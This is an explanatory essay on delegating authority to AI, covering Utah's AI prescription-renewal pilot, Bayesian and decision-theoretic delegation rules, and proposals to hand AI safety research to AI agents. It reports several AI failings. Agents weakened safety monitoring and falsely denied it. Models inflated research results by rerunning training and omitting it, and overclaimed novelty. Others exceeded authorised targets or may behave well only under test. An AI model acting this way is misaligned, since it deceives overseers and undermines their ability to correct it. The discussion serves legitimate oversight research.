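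Seeded cases can speed this up. The clinic invents a patient whose new heart medicine interacts dangerously with the drug up for renewal, and sends the request through the ordinary system, with a block that stops any prescription from going out. The clinic can also slip wrong renewals into the physician's review queue to measure the share of errors she notices, and use that share to correct the bound. Seeding lets a clinic test 50 examples of something that happens once a year. But it covers only dangers that somebody thought of, and an AI that recognised the invented patients might treat them differently.

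### Utah's numbers

Utah's renewal pilot began at the advice stage. Doctronic's proposal relied partly on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI and clinicians reached the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The study resembled a silent trial, but it tested diagnosis and treatment planning, not renewals.

Under the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025, physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. After that, they review only monthly samples.

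The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first step. The software now needs 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medications, instead of 250 in total, before that group can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is a big improvement because the original list sorted its 192 drugs into nine classes, so 250 prescriptions spread evenly would have meant about 28 in each. With 28 cases and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 10%. Drugs in the same group can still differ. The list put flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, in the same class as common blood pressure tablets, and a clean record on the tablets would have been little evidence that the software handled flecainide safely. The office later removed flecainide and one other drug.

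Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to check them all. If reviewers found no errors after 1,000 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% with full review and 3% with a 10% sample.

All the published results come from the first phase, which was still under way seven months into the partnership. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident by about three months after the launch. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the software found potential vulnerabilities that reviews of ordinary patients' requests would probably have missed. The office thought these vulnerabilities were unlikely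 to harm typical users. It did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping anyone.

Doctronic reports a figure of 97% alongside the first reviewers' 91% agreement rate. The higher figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one thought so, which gives the software two chances to pass. At that rate, 250 renewals would still include seven or eight that neither physician accepted on the information gathered, though most of these may have been harmless requests for another detail. The upper bound on the rate of such renewals would be more than 5%.

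The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, so a target of 100% agreement would make no sense. A better entry test would count unsafe renewals separately from differences of opinion.

The agreement lists benchmarks, including agreement rates, but sets no pass marks. The office's general guidance says that a tool ordinarily must reach a numeric agreement rate before it advances, and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. The office can also change or cancel the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce told the board. But there is no published figure for returning a tool to an earlier stage, so patients and physicians must rely on officials' judgement at the time.

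Outside criticism has changed the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it now has a working group that meets regularly with the office. The health law scholar Michelle Mello objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The state has since started a third-party evaluation and barred companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the office.

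Nolla Health's acne pilot hands over authority faster. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that physicians approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, review the software's decisions daily for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. A hundred cases without an error put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. That bound would be alarming for heart drugs but is easier to defend for acne creams, because most mistakes would do little harm and the patient can stop using the cream.

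### A general framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for delegation in general, including delegation from one AI system to another. The table lists the framework's main elements beside their closest equivalents in Utah's renewal pilot.

| Element | What the framework asks for | In Utah's pilot |
|---|---|---|
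| Authority | Clear roles and limits | Renewals only, from a fixed list of drugs |
| Accountability | Responsibility that passes on with the task | A named physician and an insured or self-insured company |
| Permissions | Attention to which tools and data the task needs | Only the health information needed for a renewal |
| Monitoring | Continuous, periodic or triggered by events | Monthly samples, and escalation by pharmacists |
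| Verification | More trusted delegates or costlier oversight where results are hard to check | Physicians can check the reasoning, but harm may take months to appear |
| Reversal | Stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo | Review before sending at first, and afterwards later |

The framework's most useful idea is that the amount of oversight should depend on the task. An AI that drafts emails could move to sampled review quickly, because a person can delete a bad draft. One that sends emails or deletes databases should move slowly or not at all. Under a fixed schedule of 250 cases and then 1,000, both would move at the same pace. The schedule can't be used for decisions that nobody can check, even afterwards.

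When AI agents pass parts of a task along a chain, a small misunderstanding can grow, because each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask for a person to step in, even when the request looks safe. They also want organisations to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors.

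The framework is a proposal that draws on studies of human organisations, aviation and medicine. The researchers do not test whether organisations that adopt all of it make fewer mistakes.

### Letting the evidence set the authority

A staged plan changes authority only when a count reaches a fixed number, whereas a Bayesian rule updates, after each reviewed case, the probability that the AI is good enough. Suppose the clinic thinks its software is equally likely to be good, with an error rate of 0.2%, or poor, with a rate of 2%. After 250 cases without an error, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 99%. Poor software is ten times as likely to make an error, so one error cuts the odds that the software is good by a factor of ten.

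| Evidence so far | Probability that the software is good | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 250 clean cases | 99% | Decides, with a sample reviewed |
| Then one error | 90% | Decides, with every case reviewed |
| Then a second error | 49% | Advises only |
| Then a third error | 9% | Advises only |

The clinic reviews a sample of cases if it estimates more than a 95% chance that the software is good, and every case if the estimate is between 50% and 95%. Making up for one error would take about 127 more clean cases. The result also depends on the clinic's starting estimate. If that had been 10%, 250 clean cases would have raised it to 91%, and the clinic would still be reviewing every case.

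Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, develops a more elaborate rule for decisions that can be expressed as numbers, such as how much of a fund to invest in shares:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference is a method that the organisation has validated independently, and α is the AI's share of the authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund in shares, the reference recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts 45% in shares. The rule raises or lowers α according to beliefs about current conditions, the AI's validated record and the possible consequences. It does not count the AI's stated confidence as a reason to trust it. If α falls to 0, the fund follows the reference, so taking authority back from the AI doesn't require an emergency plan.

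Dixon compared the adaptive rule with five simpler ones in simulations. The adaptive rule scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good, but a simpler rule that moved at once towards the reference did best when the AI was persistently poor. The score measured the same governance objective that the adaptive rule optimises, which gave that rule an advantage. In a replay of past markets, the adaptive rule's investment performance was only competitive. Neither test involved staff who had to take back real work. A clinic also could not split one prescription 25% to AI and 75% to a physician, though it could vary the share of cases it delegates.

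*Prescribing Partnership* (Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) tested a related idea on clinical coding, which means assigning standard codes to medical records. The system uses the AI's uncertainty and the task's importance to decide what to delegate, and a learning algorithm lowered its threshold from 0.75 to about 0.72. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong codes, was 0.82 compared with 0.74, and effort fell by 45%. This is evidence that an adjustable threshold can help with routine work, but not that the system would withdraw authority in time after a serious failure.

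### What makes withdrawal possible

Utah's office may legally end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again. Patients will keep getting their tablets only if someone is available to renew their prescriptions.

If a physician spends five minutes on each prescription renewal, 2,000 renewals a month take 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. Checking a 10% sample takes 17 hours. If a clinic cut its physicians' hours to match and then lost confidence in the software, it would have to find another 150 hours of physician time that month. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Clinics in those areas would benefit most from the software, but they would also have the most trouble finding physicians to take the work back.

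The physicians must also still be good at the work, and this can't be assumed, because detection dropped among Polish colonoscopists after AI arrived. One precaution is to keep giving physicians a random 5% of requests with no AI involved, which takes about eight hours a month in this example. This keeps them in practice and lets their decisions be compared with the AI's on a continuing basis.

Withdrawing authority doesn't undo decisions already made. If a physician finds a bad 90-day renewal the next day, she can call the patient while the bottle is nearly full. If she finds it in a monthly sample, the patient may have taken a third of the tablets. The clinic could limit the software to 30-day renewals when it first moves to sampled review, though this would mean more requests.

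Finally, somebody has to learn that something is wrong, which requires monitoring that the AI cannot alter. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever its motive, an agent that can change its own logs or alerts can make its record look clean without being any safer.

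An organisation can keep logs and alert settings under an account the agent cannot use, and compare the logs with outside records, such as a pharmacy's list of the prescriptions it received. It should also treat missing logs as a reason to return the agent to the previous stage. The company that supplies the AI also benefits when the record shows few problems. In Utah's pilot, Doctronic's own software monitors the system, so the state's plan to verify key figures independently is important.

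## Can people justify delegating decisions they cannot check?

A clinic can widen its software's authority in stages because a physician can check afterwards whether a prescription renewal was safe. For some decisions, nobody can make that check. If an AI system chooses a company's ten-year research strategy, the company may never learn whether another strategy would have worked better, so it has to decide whether to delegate based on what it knows about the AI.

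Herrmann, Levinstein and colleagues analyse the choice to delegate in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, using three properties of the delegate. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth, value alignment is how closely its goals match those of the person delegating, and reach is the range of problems and options open to it. A financial adviser, for example, may know the markets better than a client, want higher fees than the client wants to pay, and have access to funds that are closed to the public.

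### Delegating everything and delegating one thing

Suppose the AI shares the person's values and faces the same choices, so that only its beliefs differ from hers. In 2021 Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it if, and only if, she totally trusts it. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any number t,

her expectation of X, given that the AI expects at least t, ≥ t

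If a person learns that the AI expects a drug to add at least three years to a patient's life, she must also expect it to add at least three years. The same must hold for every other quantity.

The overconfident system in the first section, which was right on 95% of the answers it gave with 99% confidence, fails this test. If it bet according to its stated confidence, it would pay $97 for a bet that returns $100 when such an answer is right, and lose $2 on average. A clinic could still sensibly let it renew prescriptions if physicians would make more mistakes than it does.

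The requirement is stricter when the AI's values may differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person can then justify delegating every decision only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned with her. In every case, it must prefer the option she would prefer if she knew what it believes and wants. Suppose, for example, that the AI might care more about speed than she does. She could then face a choice between two plans that are identical unless the AI has that preference. If it does, one plan is faster and the other is the one she would want. The AI would pick the faster plan, so delegating this choice can only make her worse off.

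Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. She thinks the chance is 50%. The AI is too cautious, forecasting 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. If the ticket costs $50, the AI buys it only on wet days and makes $25 a day on average, while she would expect to make nothing. If it costs $90, the AI never buys, although she would if she saw a forecast of 60%. She still loses nothing by delegating, because she would not have paid $90 without the forecast.

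### An informed delegate with other aims

Knowing more does not always make up for having different aims. In the paper's main example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She gets nothing if she leaves it shut. On her own she always opens it, because the average value is 2. Bob knows more than Alice, because he learns one value that is not in the box before he decides.

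| Values still possible | Average if opened | Bob shares Alice's values | Opening is worth 4 more to Bob | Opening is worth 3 less to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| −5 or 8 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| −5 or 3 | −1 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |
| Alice's average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The three situations are equally likely. If Bob shares Alice's values, she earns 2.33 and should delegate. If she thinks the two shifts in his values are equally likely, she can expect 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though Bob knows more. (The paper reaches the same verdict by scoring errors and gains. Its total for the gains is wrong, but correcting it does not change the verdict.)

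Smaller differences in values would do no harm here. Bob would make exactly the choices Alice wants if opening the box were worth 0.9 more to him than to her, or 1.4 less. She should delegate even if she is unsure of his values, as long as there is more than a 20% chance that he shares hers and he otherwise has one of the two shifts. This threshold is low because a misaligned Bob leaves her only 0.08 worse off on average, while an aligned one leaves her 0.33 better off. If she could lose 1,000 times as much from a misaligned delegate as she would gain from an aligned one, she would have to be about 99.9% sure that he was aligned.

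A delegate's reach, meaning the options it can choose from, can matter more than its accuracy or values. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose only among three boxes, while Bob can choose among those three and two better ones. Averaged over the boxes each might face, she earns 0.67 and he earns 1.90, so she would gain by hiring him even for a fee of 1. Even a delegate who wanted to harm her would be worth having if its worst option were better than her best. But a delegate with more reach may also have worse options than any of hers. For example, an AI that can run a company's computer systems can do damage that an adviser cannot.

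### Where real AI systems differ

The theorems assume that the person and the AI both maximise expected utility, meaning they weight each outcome's value by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or change with the context. The alignment result also assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and it applies to a very rich set of decisions, in which any two plans can form a third that follows one plan in some circumstances and the other in the rest.

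They argue that these idealisations make delegation look easier than it is. If delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment even with a rational agent whose reasoning people understand, an opaque system is unlikely to require less. That seems right, but no organisation has to delegate every decision, so the rule for delegating one kind of decision is more useful. To apply it, people must assign probabilities to the AI's beliefs, goals and reach.

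Where outcomes are visible, a person can estimate these by delegating some cases, keeping others and comparing the results. In preliminary simulations, this trial and error usually settled on the better choice. Herrmann and colleagues point out that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It does not work at all if nobody can tell how a decision turned out.

### Handing over safety research

AI companies face this problem in their own research. Safety researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while AI agents do a growing share of the work on the next generation of systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic has said people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

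In 2025 the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer argued that his field's main goal should be to hand its work over to AI safely. He thinks it would be easier for people to build trustworthy AI researchers who could take over the problem than to work out how to make vastly superhuman systems safe themselves. He also expects human oversight to stop working before anyone decides to give it up. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, they do the work of about 5,000 people, and whoever approves each new system has little idea whether the research behind it is sound.

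Clymer compares the agents with the people they would replace. Handing a task over to the agents improves safety if they are more capable than those people at everything the task requires and also more trustworthy. Trustworthy here means that they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way until the task is finished. People also pose risks, because they make mistakes and leak secrets. But the comparison shows only which option is safer, and both could be very dangerous.

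He expects capability to be easier to establish than trustworthiness. Experts can question the agents at length, and a company can observe their ordinary work for months. Developers can also remove a year or two of research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it faster than people did. For trustworthiness, he offers four arguments that a developer could combine.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
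|---|---|---|
| The agents are aligned | Safe behaviour in tests that resemble the real task, and good reason to think the agents are not faking it | The real task may amount to years of work, which is expensive to imitate in a test |
| The agents keep one another in check | Repeated trials in which monitoring agents catch planted misconduct | Similar agents may share the same faults, and the checks will eventually fail as agents become more capable |
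| More human research would not change the verdict | Years' worth of supervised AI research on whether to hand over, which people can check in samples | It works only if people can judge each piece without understanding the whole |
| The agents gain by behaving safely | Credible rewards for safe work and for reporting misconduct | Agents may not respond to rewards as people do |

Clymer would much rather rely on alignment, and treats mutual monitoring and rewards as extra layers of protection.

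### Why hard-to-check work is the obstacle

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt examines what alignment would have to include. He mostly sets aside the danger that an AI is deliberately deceiving its testers, which he expects others to tackle separately, and asks what else people would need. He uses "deference" to mean leaving matters to an AI, which is the reverse of deferral to a person.

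Under full deference, AI systems do virtually all the building and aligning of their successors, manage outside threats and make the strategic decisions. People could no longer contain these systems if they were badly misaligned. The systems are still supposed to accept correction and shutdown, and to let people decide long-term questions such as how to govern the world. Under partial deference, people keep some of the tasks or some ability to contain the AI.

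Full deference includes questions that are hard to check, such as how to manage the risks from AI. A person can usually check a mathematical proof in far less time than it takes to find one. Checking several years' worth of strategic or philosophical work could take people many months or even years, because they would have to think through much of it again. In some fields, even extra effort does not produce a reliable answer. If developers train an AI on human verdicts about such work, it may learn to reproduce human mistakes.

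Greenblatt suggests testing AI on similar work that people can judge. String theory is one candidate because people have already done a lot of it. Testers could withhold past results from the AI and see how far it gets. Research groups also have unpublished work that no model has had access to. A trial project could be a fifth as long as the real one, so he worries less about length than about having no one who can judge the work.

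He would also measure how much good behaviour depends on the quality of supervision. In an example with invented figures, developers compare two training methods. They use each method to train three versions of an AI, whose supervisors have one, four and 16 hours respectively to check each answer. Experts then spend 100 hours checking each piece in a sample of the finished work.

| Supervisors' time per answer in training | Seriously flawed work, method A | Seriously flawed work, method B |
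|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 4% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 4% | 4% |

With 16 hours of supervision, the methods look equally good. But method B gets worse as supervision weakens, so it would probably do badly on work that supervisors can hardly judge. Method A's results give some reason for hope, but applying them to such work is still an extrapolation, because the experts can only grade work they can assess in 100 hours. Greenblatt expects tests like these to help developers improve their systems, but not to provide a high level of assurance.

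He aims for an AI with judgement as good as the best human experts' and as conscientious as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. He would hand over to systems that are only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are easier to supervise and, he thinks, less likely to deceive people. Those systems could decide later whether to build stronger ones.

### The research judgement of current models

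The research group Epoch AI has run a small version of the test Clymer proposed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a better way to train a language model, with 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the models' results with a recent training method, invented by humans, that neither model had seen. It trains a language model to learn from its own past mistakes.

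On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The models' accounts of their work are a bigger problem for delegation. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. They recognised in their working records that this would inflate the results, but Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both also described some methods as new, though these were borrowed, had little effect, or both. Owen and Bye do not know how much of this was deliberate, but they conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully.

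They could catch these exaggerations because they had the records and could measure how well each trained model performed. The quality of a long strategy paper can't be measured that way. If an agent tried ten lines of argument and reported only the most persuasive, a reader might have no way to tell.

Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly by rebuilding the human method without crediting it. So these models still have difficulty carrying out good ideas, as well as coming up with them. However, the test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast.

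Epoch AI has also given models its own staff's work. In an October test, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when marked by the standards for human work. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee on any task. On research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the key findings.

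The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a concern for any plan to have AI systems judge whether AI research is good enough to act on.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics whose questions have definite answers. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that excels where people can mark the answers will match an ordinary employee where quality is a matter of judgement.

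### Good behaviour during tests

One objection to this testing is that an AI might behave well only while people are testing it. OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate to GPT-6 Astra with greater confidence, partly because of a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This is good evidence of progress on one fault, but it does not show what Astra would do if it did not think it was being tested, or whether it has other faults.

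Clymer replies that safe behaviour normally carries over to similar tasks. It would be odd for behaviour to worsen suddenly unless an intelligent adversary, possibly the AI itself, caused it. So if developers can rule out outside tampering and deliberate faking by the AI, tests that resemble the real task are good evidence of how the AI will behave. He thinks researchers can learn by experiment which kinds of training lead to faking.

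Critics answer that Clymer has postponed the central problem. If developers detect deceptive reasoning and train the AI until the signs disappear, they may have removed the deception or only the signs. Clymer suggests keeping a separate detection method out of training and using it to check the result, though he agrees this is tricky. This is a reasonable research programme, but a developer who wanted to hand over to AI today could not cite results from it.

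An AI could also fail without any deception. A kind and honest musician put in charge of a country's economy might ruin it for lack of skills that everyday life had never tested, and nobody would conclude that the kindness had been an act. An AI that is honest and obedient in every test could likewise make poor decisions about a new kind of problem. Clymer answers that developers must test for those skills separately, and that people can still forbid the worst actions outright. That helps with foreseeable disasters, but much of the work he wants to hand over involves problems nobody has met before.

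### Errors passed on to successors

If each AI system builds the next, small faults could grow. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems are good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned. Clymer compares this to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a gentle push.

The hope depends on how many inherited faults each generation repairs. Suppose each generation introduces two new faults. If it also repairs half of those it inherits, the total never exceeds four. If it repairs none, there are 20 faults after ten generations, or about 52 if inherited faults also multiply by 20% each time. Nobody has measured the rate of repair for AI systems that build other AI systems.

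Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. If the first systems start out well, he thinks the chance that they would manage the risks is perhaps more than 90%, even with only a month or so of lead over outside threats. This is a personal estimate, and most of the difficulty is in getting systems that start out well. Clymer admits that he does not know whether the ball would roll back. He argues that AI agents could investigate the question as well as people could, so handing over would not make things worse. That holds only if the agents do not all share a blind spot. A mistaken idea that persuades one copy of a model may persuade every copy, whereas a human reviewer might have rejected it.

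A deeper objection is that if people cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, it is hard to see how their feedback could train the first AI in the chain to do so. Clymer proposes training the AI to copy how careful researchers change their minds in response to evidence, rather than their current conclusions. An AI that could faithfully do three months of such a researcher's work would help build one that could do six months, and so on, with each step small enough to check.

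Critics object that several researchers working for three months can't always replace one who thinks for six, because some reasoning has to happen in sequence, and that a system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe as a whole. Clymer says that he chose this scheme to illustrate the idea and expects the real process to look different. His case still depends on models that behave well on work people can check also behaving well on work they can't. The Epoch AI results are discouraging, since the models misdescribed even work that people could check.

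### Pressure to hand over early

Competition may lead people to delegate decisions before the evidence shows whether they should. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft from a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, distinguishes two steps that people often confuse. The first is to put AI systems in a position where they could do great harm if they chose to. The second is to let them make the decisions, even if a person still formally approves each one. The group expects those in charge of AI programmes to take the first step too early, while the risks are still high, and the second too late, when human approval mostly slows things down.

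One reader objected that the first step is hard to define. A company's employees could together ruin it, but nobody says that its shareholders have given up control. On this view, it is better to ask how many independent checks remain and how much power any one system has. Both are also easier to measure.

Greenblatt says a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. If there is no more time, he thinks full deference is probably the best option left, though he does not argue for this in the essay. He also worries that companies could put off preparing for a handover because it sounds frightening, yet keep building more powerful systems.

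Whether to delay handing over decisions depends partly on what could go wrong during the delay. Suppose handing them over now has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and six more months of testing would halve that chance. If a rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in those months, waiting lowers the total risk to about 24% and is the better choice. If the rival's chance is 25%, waiting raises the total to about 36%, so it is better to hand over now. Nobody can check these probabilities either, and a company that wants to move first has a reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals.

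People can also defer to AI systems on some decisions and keep others for themselves. Greenblatt suggests that people could go on making strategic decisions while AI systems do most of the other work, until people have reason to trust later systems with strategy too. Some experiments on AI oversight have also found that people working alongside AI can catch errors that the AI misses. Keeping people involved slows the work, though, and the slowdown matters more as the agents get faster and the human share of the total time grows.

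The box example suggests basing the choice to delegate on how much could be lost, since Alice could reasonably take a chance on Bob when she would lose little if he were misaligned. A developer could let agents design and run experiments now, keep full records of their work and have people repeat a random sample of the experiments, which would expose the kind of inflated results that Owen and Bye found. People should still decide whether to train a more capable successor, because that decision may be irreversible.
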